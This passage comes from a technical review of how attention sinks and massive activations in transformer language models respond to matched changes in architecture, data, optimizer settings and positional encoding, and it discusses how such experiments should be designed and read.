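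This also matches computation, because nearly all the work in an MLP is multiplying inputs by weights. If a researcher removes the gate but keeps the hidden size at 1,536, the model loses 11.8 million weights, a fifth of its non-embedding weights. Any change in the sink ratio could then come from either the missing gate or the smaller model size.

Gu and colleagues don't state the hidden size of their plain MLPs, and it can't be inferred from their losses. The variant with a plain GeLU MLP reaches a loss of 3.79, and the one with a gated GeLU MLP reaches 3.73. This gap of 0.06 isn't enough to show that the plain variant was smaller, because the two GeLU models in the table differ by almost as much and have equal numbers of parameters.

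Runs are harder to match when a component is removed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a variant with additional attention layers in place of all the MLP blocks, but don't say how many they added. In the 7B model, an attention block has 67 million weights and an MLP block has 135 million. Replacing each MLP block with one attention block would shrink the model from 6.5 to 4.3 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Using two attention blocks per MLP block would keep the size about the same but triple the number of heads from 1,024 to 3,072, so the sink ratio would be averaged over a different set of heads.

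Another option is to compare models at equal loss, for instance by using an earlier checkpoint of the baseline. Sinks become more common during training, so a variant that learns slowly could have fewer of them because it has learned less. Matching the loss doesn't remove every effect of training, however. The small baseline reached a loss of 3.70 with a sink ratio of 32% at a high learning rate, and a loss of 3.67 with a sink ratio of 6% at a low learning rate and four times as many steps.

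Researchers also have to decide how close two losses must be. Gu and colleagues describe models with losses from 3.71 to 3.81 as comparable, a range of about 10% in perplexity. That seems acceptable for testing whether sinks exist at all but is rather loose for comparing a ratio of 18% with one of 20%.

### Learning rates and seeds

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value depends on the architecture. Both studies use a single rate for nearly all their architectural variants. If researchers pick a rate because it suits the baseline, each variant may train at a rate that doesn't suit it. The losses in this example are invented:

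| Learning rate | Baseline | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3.10 | 2.99 |
| 0.0004 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 0.0008 | 3.05 | 3.20 |

The baseline looks better by 0.06 when both models train at a shared learning rate of 0.0004, but the variant is better by 0.01 when each trains at its own best rate. Comparing models at a shared rate can also mislead about the sink ratio, which depends on the learning rate too.

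The direction of this bias is hard to determine in the two studies because neither baseline trains at its best learning rate. Doubling the learning rate lowered the loss of the small baseline from 3.73 to 3.70 and the perplexity of the 7B baseline from 10.1 to 10.0. A variant with a lower best rate could therefore have had an advantage.

A fairer design gives every model the same tuning effort, for example three learning rates each, and picks each model's best run by validation loss. Picking by sink ratio would bias the comparison, because sink ratio is the outcome being measured. Gu and colleagues tried several learning rates and weight decays for only one architectural variant, which replaces softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token independently. Its sink ratio, which they had to compute from proxy scores, stayed below 1% in all six settings, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely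 to explain the lack of sinks.

Matched runs can also differ by chance. The random seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training text, so changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model. Neither study reports repeated seeds or error bars. The best available hint about the size of this noise comes from runs in which Gu and colleagues changed only the batch size, which they judge to have no effect. The sink ratio in those runs ranged from 16.19% to 18.18%, a difference of less than two heads. A gap of that size between two variants probably means little, although different seeds might produce larger gaps.

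Using a single baseline run makes this worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare 40 variants with one baseline run, which has a ratio of 46.0%. If that ratio was unusually low by chance, all 40 variants would look too high by comparison. Training the baseline five times would take only four more runs and would give a rough estimate of noise to use in every comparison. Training each of the 41 models with three learning rates and three seeds would take 369 runs, which is hardly practical at this size.

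If training stops too early, error bars don't show whether a difference between two models will last. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer* reports early losses of 2.245 ± 0.005 for the standard transformer and 2.220 ± 0.005 for the GeLU variant. That gap of 0.025 is well outside the error bars, but it had shrunk to 0.002 by the end of training.

### What a single swap can show

If a variant still has the phenomenon, the component it lacks is not necessary for the phenomenon. This is the safest inference from matched runs, because one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. Poor tuning or an unlucky seed hardly weakens the inference, as long as the variant predicts text reasonably well. The inference covers only the version of the component that the researchers replaced.

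A phenomenon can also survive a change to a component and still be affected by it. Gu and colleagues conclude that position encoding, MLP design, the place of normalization and the number of heads do not affect the "emergence" of sinks. Sinks do appear in all of their variants of these kinds that trained properly, but the sink ratio, which is the proportion of heads with a sink, ranges from 10.68% to 33.13%.

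If the phenomenon disappears, the component matters under this particular recipe, unless the variant trained badly, needs more steps before the phenomenon appears, or has the phenomenon in a place that the measure doesn't cover. For example, when Gu and colleagues gave each head a key bias, a learned key that belongs to no token, the sink ratio for the first token fell from 18.18% to zero, but 73% of heads now had their sink on the bias. Even a real disappearance doesn't show that the component is sufficient, since other parts of the model may also be needed to produce the phenomenon.

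If the phenomenon becomes weaker or stronger, the component modulates it. This inference depends most on tuning and seeds, because readers cannot tell a small effect from noise without knowing how much the baseline varies. In the small models, a fall from 18% to 9% is probably real, but a fall from 18% to 17% is a difference of about one head and could be noise.

Matched runs can also separate two phenomena that usually occur together. If a variant has attention sinks but no massive activations, massive activations are not necessary for sinks, even if the two occur together in released models. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the 7B study, uses this reasoning to argue that pre-norm causes them to occur together. Observing Llama 2 alone could not show this, because both appear at the same tokens and depth in that model.

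Single swaps can fail completely when components interact. Suppose that two components, A and B, can each contribute to a phenomenon. It may need only one of them, or it may need both:

| Components in the model | Phenomenon if either is enough | Phenomenon if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| Only A | Yes | No |
| Only B | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

Researchers who swap one component at a time train only the models in the first three rows. If either component is enough to produce the phenomenon, it persists after each swap, and they may conclude that neither component matters. They would need to train the model without both to discover the mistake. If the phenomenon needs both components, each swap removes it, and each component on its own looks like the cause. The first case is a serious possibility for attention sinks, because Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest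 that training builds them from whatever components are available.

Testing combinations of swaps quickly increases the number of runs. For six components with two options each, a baseline and all single swaps take 7 runs. Adding every pair brings the total to 22, and all combinations take 64. One way to limit the number is to test combinations only where a single swap changes two things at once. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid, for example, changes the function that scores each token and drops the division that makes the weights add up to one. Gu and colleagues therefore trained sigmoid models both with and without the division. They left out the remaining combination, softmax's exponential without the division, because its values tend to explode.

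A phenomenon can survive every architectural swap without being caused by language modelling itself. Two components may be substituting for each other, or the cause may be something that no swap changed. For example, all the architectural variants in both studies add each block's output to a residual stream, and all of them train with AdamW. These runs also never vary the task, so they don't compare learning to predict text with learning something else.

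Some evidence suggests that text isn't essential. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Darcet and colleagues, who found outlier tokens with unusually large vectors in vision transformers, which process images. These may not be the same phenomenon as the sinks in language models, but they show that transformers can develop something similar without text. To test the role of language modelling directly, researchers have to keep the architecture fixed and change the training data or the objective.

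## Runs that change the data, the objective or the optimizer

The 60M and 7B studies both include runs that keep the architecture fixed and change the training data, the objective or the optimizer settings. These runs test what the task and the training recipe contribute to sinks and massive activations. They also show how much the measurements can vary with the same architecture, which gives a scale for judging the effect of changing a component.

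### Training text

In the small baseline, sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. To test whether the amount of distinct text matters, Gu and colleagues cut the training set from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million and still trained for 20,000 steps. That is about 400 passes through the smallest set, compared with four through the full one. With 50 or 100 million tokens, the sink ratio stayed below 1%.

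Training sets this small also cause overfitting, where a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text. Gu and colleagues attribute the missing sinks to the lack of data, not to overfitting. But these models started to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, just when sinks would normally appear, so the runs can't separate the two explanations. They do show that this architecture can train on next-token prediction for 20,000 steps without forming sinks.

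Other runs changed only the opening tokens of each training chunk. The table gives the sink ratio at each position, with a dash where the paper reports no figure.

| Change to the training chunks | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random token in position 1 | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random token in position 2 | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random tokens in positions 1 and 2 | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
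| Same token always in position 1 | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Same token always in position 2 | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
| Same token always in position 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

A random first token carries no information about the text that follows, yet it raised the ratio by the equivalent of about seven heads. So a sink token doesn't need to carry useful information. Why the sink moved to the second token when the first two were both random is less clear. With more random tokens, sinks tended to disappear.

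The fixed-token runs had the largest effect, and they limit how much the causal mask can explain. In all of them, token 1 was still the only token that could attend only to itself, but it lost its sink entirely when the fixed token was in position 2 or 3. This is probably because having the same token in every chunk gives the heads a nearly constant key from the start of training, so the model doesn't have to learn to produce one from whatever word comes first.

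Many released models are trained with a special start token, and the fixed-token runs suggest that this practice alone could greatly raise the sink ratio. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that sinks form regardless of how the training data includes the start token, but that always putting it first changes how the model builds them. GPT-2 and Llama also differ in their use of a start token, so data preparation could explain part of the gap between their sink ratios.

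### Prefixes and windows

Gu and colleagues also made two changes to which tokens can attend to which. They treat both as changes to the objective, although each also alters the attention mask.

In prefix language modelling, the first few tokens can attend to one another in both directions, and the loss covers only the tokens after them. Ordinary language modelling is the case of a one-token prefix, since nothing comes before token 1 to predict it from. With a prefix of five tokens, a sequence still had a single sink, but it could fall on prefix tokens other than the first. The massive activation fell on the same token as the sink. None of the five attends only to itself, so a token can become a sink without that isolation. This is compatible with the intervention by Li and colleagues on Llama 2, which showed that isolation can create a sink.

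In window attention, which Mistral 7B uses, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Token 1 was still a sink for tokens whose window included it. For later tokens, the earliest token in the window typically did not become a sink. That earliest token changes at each position, so it can't serve as a constant target.

Small windows prevented sinks, but part of this result may come from how sinks were measured. On a 64-token sequence with a window of 19, only 19 tokens can attend to token 1. Even if all of them gave it their full attention, token 1's average attention would be 19/64, or 0.297, which is below the threshold of 0.3. If Gu and colleagues applied their usual formula, only windows of 20 tokens or more could have produced a sink head.

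### Learning rate, weight decay and length of training

Both studies varied the learning rate around the baseline and removed weight decay. The first three columns of numbers below come from the 7B runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

| Change to the recipe | 7B perplexity | 7B sink ratio | 7B largest activation | 60M loss | 60M sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 3.73 | 18.18% |
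| Learning rate × 1/4 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 | 3.92 | 2.90% |
| Learning rate × 1/2 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 | 3.78 | 11.21% |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 | 3.70 | 32.23% |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 | – | – |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 | 3.72 | 15.20% |
| Twice the training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 | – | – |

At both sizes, the sink ratio fell with a lower learning rate, rose when the rate doubled and fell somewhat without weight decay. Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation while the sink ratio fell, and doubling the training tokens halved that activation while the ratio rose. Larger activations need not mean more sinks, because once a few channels dominate a vector, making them larger hardly changes the vector after normalization.

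Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink ratio "a robust proxy for optimization health", because most of their badly tuned runs have a low one. One of their own runs is an exception. When they kept the learning rate constant after warm-up instead of lowering it over time, perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7, but the ratio rose to 56.8%. The small models contradict the claim more directly. Gu and colleagues lengthened training in proportion as they lowered the learning rate:

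| Learning rate | Steps | Loss | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 3.79 | 23.44% |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 3.73 | 18.18% |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 3.68 | 16.81% |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 3.67 | 6.29% |

In each successive row, the model predicts text better and has fewer sinks. The sink ratio therefore isn't a reliable sign of how well a variant trained.

Stronger weight decay gives similar evidence. In the small models, values from 0 to 0.01 all produced a sink ratio of about 15%, so sinks don't require weight decay. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the ratio, to 41.08%, although the loss got worse, from 3.73 to 3.80. At 2.0 the ratio dropped to 6.13%, but the loss had risen to 4.23.

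### Loss on late positions only

In the 7B study, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models on long sequences but computed the loss only over a chosen range of positions. In a run with the range 1,024 to 4,096, the model still received the start of each sequence as input, but the loss included only predictions made with at least about a thousand tokens of context.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
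|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving the first thousand or so positions out of the loss cut the sink ratio to less than a third and raised the largest activation tenfold, with no change in perplexity. Very large activations are therefore not sufficient for a high sink ratio. Having fewer predictions to learn from can't alone explain the drop, because the run with the loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120 had about as many predictions per sequence as the baseline and an even lower sink ratio.

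Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that models use sinks for short-range prediction. They observe that heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. Such a head can use the sink to ignore distant tokens that don't help. On this view, a model that never has to predict from a short context has less need for sinks.

This reading has two problems. A prediction at position 3,000 also depends on nearby words and has far more distant tokens to ignore, so the need for a sink should persist there. The study also measures sinks on 64-token sequences, which lie entirely within the range excluded from the loss. The models were never trained to predict at these positions, so their attention there may differ from their attention later on. The runs show that sinks in short texts depend on training with short contexts. Measuring the attention of tokens beyond position 1,024 would show whether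 these models still have sinks where they were trained to predict.

That measurement would also help test a rival explanation from Barbero and colleagues. Each attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and with many layers and long texts the token vectors can become too similar. A sink slows the mixing because its small value vector adds little. Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the start token.

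This explanation predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer contexts, and Barbero and colleagues report that their training runs confirm it. The 7B runs offer little support. When the loss covers all positions, the sink ratio rises only from 42.1% to 46.3% as the context grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and then stays level up to 4,096. The sharp fall in the late-position runs is weaker evidence against the mixing explanation than it looks, because a 64-token text has little mixing to prevent.

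### How massive activations grow during training

A final checkpoint alone doesn't show whether massive activations were still growing when training stopped. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through checkpoints up to step 143,000. They tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer, because small models don't reach the usual threshold of 100. Massive activations were absent at the start of training, but by the end the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

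In most middle layers, the ratio was still rising slowly at the end of training. In the first and last few layers it typically peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. One formula with five adjustable numbers fits both patterns:

$$f(t) = A e^{-kx}\log x + K, \qquad x = bt + c$$

Here $t$ is the training step, and each layer has its own values of $A$, $k$, $K$, $b$ and $c$. The formula accounts for 98.4% of the variation on average over 188 layers. It describes curves already measured and doesn't explain their shape. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that a model's design governs the growth, but the Pythia models share one training recipe apart from small adjustments, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of the recipe.

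McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested weight decay directly. They trained a 51M-parameter model for 40,000 steps, took a checkpoint from near the point where its activations were largest, and trained it for another 8,000 steps with and without weight decay, using the same batches in the same order. With a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11% under weight decay and kept rising without it. The causal result applies to the median, while the massive activation itself was noisier and levelled off instead of declining.

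They also repeated the run with weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier and lower, with a height roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. Quadrupling the decay therefore halves the peak. Their explanation starts from the AdamW update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights that write into the massive channel, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling. While the activation grows, its size $m$ is roughly proportional to the size of $w$. Weight decay then pulls it down with a strength proportional to $\lambda m$. If the upward push from the gradient weakens as $c/m$, for some constant $c$, the two balance when

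$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

McClendon and colleagues inferred the form $c/m$ from the measured peaks, so the square root isn't an independent prediction. The balance also doesn't explain the decline after the peak. During that decline the weights kept growing, from 10.8 to 11.5 in total size, but for unknown reasons they produced less activation per unit of weight.

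The claim that weight decay drives the growth and decline of activations is consistent with the 7B result, where the largest activation appeared without any weight decay. In both studies, weight decay limits the size of activations, and removing it lets them grow further. The formula has no finite peak at zero decay, so the 7B run's value of 12,275 presumably depends on when training stopped. Under the square-root rule, a weight decay of about 0.01 would give an activation 3.2 times the baseline's. The smaller activation after 200 billion tokens also fits a late decline, although it comes from a separate run whose learning rate probably fell more slowly.

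The agreement is only in direction. The massive activation in the 51M model was about 45 when it began to decline, far below the usual threshold, and other channels were nearly as large. In large or long-trained models, a few channels are much larger than the rest. In the 410M Pythia model, for example, the top three channels accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training.

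In one layer of the 51M model, the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median climbed steadily to about 400 because the median shrank faster. The rising curves in the Pythia models may therefore partly reflect a falling median.

The random seed determines which channels carry the massive activations. Three 410M Pythia models that differed only in their seeds had no channel in common among their top three. The number of these channels, the layer where they first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. A variant's massive activation being in a different channel or layer from the baseline's is therefore not enough to show that the changed component matters.

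### How large a component effect has to be

In the small models, halving or doubling the learning rate moves the sink ratio between 11.21% and 32.23%. The variants that changed position encoding, MLP design, normalization placement or number of heads span almost the same range, from 10.68% to 33.13%, excluding the model with a relative position encoding, which trained badly. These variants all share one recipe, so the differences between them may still be real effects of the components. But a new component can also change how a given learning rate affects the model.

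Gu and colleagues multiplied all attention weights by a constant and proved that this apparent change to the architecture is exactly equivalent to rescaling the initial values of one weight matrix, along with its learning rate and two other AdamW settings. With a constant of 0.2, the sink ratio fell from 18.18% to 9.41% at practically the same loss. From these ratios alone, a reader could have credited the fall to a new attention mechanism.

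In 7B runs with a perplexity of 10.7 or better, changes to the optimizer settings or the number of training tokens produced sink ratios from 20.9% to 63.3% and largest activations from 1,848 to 12,275. The lowest sink ratio came from a run with a different AdamW setting for averaging squared gradients. A component swap therefore has a clearly larger effect than ordinary changes to the training recipe only if it moves the sink ratio or the largest activation outside these ranges.

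For the small models, which have a baseline of 18.18%, the corresponding limits are about 6%, from the run with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 80,000 steps, and 41%, from the run with a weight decay of 0.5. The key bias and the unnormalized sigmoid both bring the first-token ratio to almost zero, well below the lower limit. A change from 18% to 25% falls within the limits, so researchers would need separately tuned runs and several seeds to attribute it to the component.

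## Runs that change the positional encoding

Sinks usually fall on the first token, so the positional encoding might put them there. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained five variants of their small model, four with a different encoding in place of the rotary one and one with no positional encoding. The table gives each sink ratio and the equivalent number of heads out of 80.

| Positional encoding | What it changes | Sink ratio | Sink heads | Validation loss |
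|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20.35% | 16.3 | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal | Token vectors | 32.73% | 26.2 | 3.74 |
| Learned | Token vectors | 33.13% | 26.5 | 3.79 |
| Relative | Attention scores | 35.53% | 28.4 | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | Attention scores | 20.78% | 16.6 | 3.71 |
| Rotary (baseline) | Queries and keys | 18.18% | 14.5 | 3.73 |

The model without positional encoding has slightly more sink heads than the baseline. Its perplexity is about 8% higher, which is close enough to test whether sinks require the encoding. The result shows that sinks can form without it, and Kaul and colleagues found the same in a different design, using a GPT-2 without position encoding.

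ALiBi should make sinks on the first token harder to form, because it penalizes distant tokens. At position 64, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 31.5 from the first token's score, which makes a sink almost impossible in that head, while the head with the flattest slope subtracts only 0.25. The ALiBi model still has about two more sink heads than the baseline, presumably among the heads with flat slopes.

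The sink ratio varies by a factor of 1.8 among the models that trained properly. The two models whose encodings add a vector to each token have about 12 more sink heads than the baseline, while runs with different batch sizes differ by fewer than two. But changes to the training recipe alone moved the ratio just as far, and each encoding had only one run. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that the position vector makes part of the first token's input the same in every text. Putting the same token first in every training chunk raised the ratio even more, to 74%. Adding one learned vector to the first token of a rotary model would test this explanation.

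### A variant that trained badly

The relative encoding has the highest sink ratio in the table, but its loss of 5.45 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of only 0.4%.

The formula for this encoding suggests why the model trained badly. The encoding comes from T5, an older Google model that sorts distances between tokens into 32 buckets and learns an offset to the attention score for each bucket. Gu and colleagues' formula instead adds the bucket number itself:

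$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i k_j^\top + g(i-j), \qquad g(i-j) = i-j \ \text{ for distances below } 16$$

For longer distances, $g$ keeps rising until it reaches 31. The formula would add 0 to a token's score for itself and 15 to its score for the token 15 places back. If the training code used this formula, every head would start out biased toward distant tokens and would have trouble using nearby words. The first token is always the most distant, so the formula itself would push attention toward it. The printed formula may just be a notation error, although Gu and colleagues' proof for this encoding also gives the most distant tokens the most attention.

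An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the bad loss. Whatever the reason, this run is no evidence for or against an effect of relative encoding on sinks. The run would need to be repeated with learned offsets and a few learning rates.

### How a model finds the first token without an encoding

With neither a causal mask nor a positional encoding, shuffling the other tokens leaves a token's attention output unchanged, because a weighted sum is the same in any order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that causal attention does depend on token order, because moving a token changes which other tokens can attend to it.

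Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that language models without positional encodings remained competitive with standard ones across several datasets, model sizes and text lengths. Probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's internal vectors, showed that these models represent absolute position. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before each one.

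The causal mask makes the first token the easiest to recognize, because that token attends only to itself, while every later token gets an average over itself and the tokens before it. If a head spreads its attention evenly over unrelated values, the variance of its output halves from token 1 to token 2 but falls by only 2% from token 50 to token 51, so later neighbours are much harder to tell apart. The first token can be distinguished even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found positional information in a transformer with random weights and random input vectors, and probes recovered it better from deeper networks.

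Sinks also form without positional encoding in very small networks. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained two-layer attention networks without it on sequences free of position bias. With a causal mask, the sink appeared on the first token. With a prefix mask, sinks appeared on all the prefix tokens, whether there were two, four or six, so the location depended on the mask.

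A distinctive token can compete with the first position, but only near the start of the sequence. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed token at a chosen position during pre-training. At position 2, it drew attention away from the first token, in line with Gu and colleagues' fixed-token runs. When it was inserted at about position 16 or later, the first token remained the sink, possibly because the tokens before the inserted one can't attend to it and need another sink.

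Rotary models seem to rely on the causal mask too. A rotary score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions, at least when the token vectors carry no position. Yet Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that absolute position helps predict the scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, mostly for the first five query positions. Removing the causal mask from the trained models left 9% to 35% of this effect.

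They attribute the mask's share to the softmax denominator, which has one term for token 1, two for token 2 and so on. They measured scores before softmax, so the denominator can't affect those scores directly. It must act through the attention outputs of earlier layers, which change the vectors that later layers receive.

### Repeated tokens and GPT-2's position vectors

The encoding matters more when a text consists of one token repeated $T$ times. Without position vectors, the copies enter the first layer identical and stay identical in every later one, because each head only averages copies of one value vector $v$:

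$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v = v \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j} = v$$

Normalization, the MLP and the residual addition treat each token separately, so they can't make the copies differ either.

With no encoding at all, the copies also share one query and one key, so every score has the same value $s$ and attention is uniform:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^s}{t\,e^s} = \frac{1}{t}$$

Rotary encoding and ALiBi keep the copies identical too, because they change only the attention weights. The weights themselves are no longer uniform, since the scores now depend on distance. For rotary encoding, Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the weight of any one token:

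$$A_{t,j} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi} + t - 1}$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest score that the lengths of the query and key allow. The limit approaches zero as the text gets longer, but with $\xi = 2$ and 64 tokens it still allows a weight of 46%. The proof alone therefore doesn't rule out sinks in a 64-token test, but Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 0% in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All the copies have massive activations in these models, so none stands out as a target for attention.

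*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026; RoPE is short for rotary encoding) reports that one different token can restore the sink in a 64-token sequence that otherwise repeats a single token. With the different token in first, second or third position, the first token's sink ratio in Llama 2 7B rose from zero to 78%, 80% and 68% respectively. When the different token is third, the first two tokens are identical and have to share the attention. This probably explains why, if a sink head must give the first token more than half of its attention, the ratio is only 8% with the different token third, compared with 65% when it is second. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, at 7% to 16%, and almost absent in Pythia 1B.

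In GPT-2 the copies differ from the start because of the learned position vectors $p_t$, and GPT-2 XL kept a sink ratio of 62.28% on repeated tokens. Gu and colleagues then changed its position vectors on the same kind of text. They either overwrote $p_1$ with the vector of a later position $t$ or swapped the two:

| Position $t$ | Token 1 after overwriting | Token 1 after swapping | Token $t$ after swapping |
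|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20% | 1.44% | 57.63% |
| 10 | 2.36% | 3.73% | 54.48% |
| 15 | 7.73% | 6.78% | 52.81% |
| 20 | 10.63% | 8.95% | 51.70% |
| 25 | 10.97% | 9.42% | 51.13% |

The sink moves with $p_1$, even to tokens that can attend to many earlier ones, so in this model the first position vector matters far more than being unable to attend to any other token. The causal mask may account for the smaller sink that remains on token 1, but Gu and colleagues don't explain why that sink grows with $t$.

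A result from Ran-Milo and colleagues appears to contradict this, but they intervened later in the model than Gu and colleagues, who changed its input. In the smallest GPT-2, they swapped the first two position vectors in the output of the first MLP, and 99% of the attention to the first token remained. At that point, the MLP has already converted $p_1$ into the extreme values that produce the sink. When they swapped the converted vectors, $p_t + \mathrm{MLP}(p_t)$, only 6% of the attention remained. Setting the first token's word vector to zero had practically no effect, so the sink depends on the position, not the word.

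They also removed every position vector from the trained model, which left 17.5% of the attention to the first token. This suggests that the sink in that model largely depends on positional encoding. But the model that Gu and colleagues trained without an encoding has as many sinks as their baseline, so a finding about how the sink works in GPT-2 may not transfer to other models with sinks.

### Whether rotary encoding creates sinks

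Nearly all recent open models use rotary encoding, so its effect matters most in practice. Kiya and colleagues tested it in five trained models, on 64-token texts without a start token. They gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In a separate test, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as the mask forces the first token to do. The table gives the sink ratios for the token altered in each test.

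| Model | Token 1, unchanged | Token 1, random rotation | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.05% | 92.73% | 0.73% | 83.97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.18% | 91.33% | 0.12% | 74.24% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.43% | 15.25% | 3.73% | 15.09% |
| Qwen2 7B | 81.73% | 79.31% | 0.00% | 50.85% |
| Pythia 1B | 73.37% | 75.47% | 0.00% | 47.03% |

Changing the rotation never lowered the ratio by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Forcing a token to attend only to itself created a sink in every model, though a weak one in Mistral. Doing this in three early layers produced at least 90% of the full effect, while doing it in middle or late layers produced almost none. This experiment extends Li and colleagues' intervention on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to more model families.

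Kiya and colleagues argue that the unmixed value vector matters, rather than the attention pattern itself. The repeated-token tests support this, because every copy of the token receives an unmixed value while spreading its attention over many tokens. The support is good in the Llama and Qwen models but poor in Pythia 1B.

The rotation test supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. It changes only the first token's key. Each head in Llama 2 rotates 64 pairs of numbers at different speeds, and 30 of them turn by less than half a radian over 63 positions. A head's sink could depend on these slow pairs, in which case the change would hardly affect it. All five models were also trained with rotary encoding, so the test can't show what would happen in a model trained without it.

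In the matched runs, replacing rotary encoding with ALiBi or with no positional encoding leaves the sink ratio at 20% to 21%. Both kinds of evidence therefore indicate that rotary encoding isn't what creates sinks, though it may still influence them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* discusses a suggestion that slower rotation weakens the first token's advantage and allows sinks at other positions. Slow rotation can't be sufficient for these secondary sinks, because CodeLlama and several other model families with very slow rotation don't have them.

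Ruscio and colleagues disagree with Kiya and colleagues about the first position, and hold that the sink belongs to the special start token. When they replaced the start token in Llama 3.2 1B with a random uncommon token, the strongest average attention to the first position fell below 0.05. But Llama 3.2 3B kept a ratio of 92% without a start token, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations for nearly any first token in seven models.

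Some of Ruscio and colleagues' results also fit their view poorly. After they moved the start token further into the text, the first position of the 1B model still received attention of up to 0.59. For Mistral, they report a value below 0.40 with a random first token, but this doesn't show a drop because the unmodified model's value was 0.27.

Kiya and colleagues' results suggest that the start token and the first position both contribute to attention sinks. When they swapped the start token with the token at position 16, the sink ratios in Llama 2 7B were 92% at the first position and 76% at position 16. In Mistral they were 17% and 64%, so the start token matters much more there.

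## Runs that change the MLP

In trained Llama and Qwen models, gated MLPs write the massive activations into the residual stream, and their output can grow with the square of their input. If the gate causes massive activations, a model trained without it should not develop them. That model should also have few sinks if sinks depend on massive activations.

GPT-2 gives some reason to doubt that massive activations require a gated MLP, because it develops them without one. But it also has biases and learned position vectors, which might make up for the missing gate. In matched runs, researchers can remove the gate and keep the rest of the Llama design.

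### Six activation functions at 60M parameters

Gu and colleagues trained their small model six times, using a plain MLP in three runs and a gated one in the other three. Each gated MLP uses the same nonlinear function as one of the plain ones, so the runs form three pairs. ReLU, the simplest of these functions, leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| Function | Sink ratio, plain | Sink ratio, gated | Loss, plain | Loss, gated |
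|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.90% | 13.88% | 3.82 | 3.75 |
| GeLU | 14.76% | 17.86% | 3.79 | 3.73 |
| Swish | 17.89% | 18.18% (baseline) | 3.80 | 3.73 |

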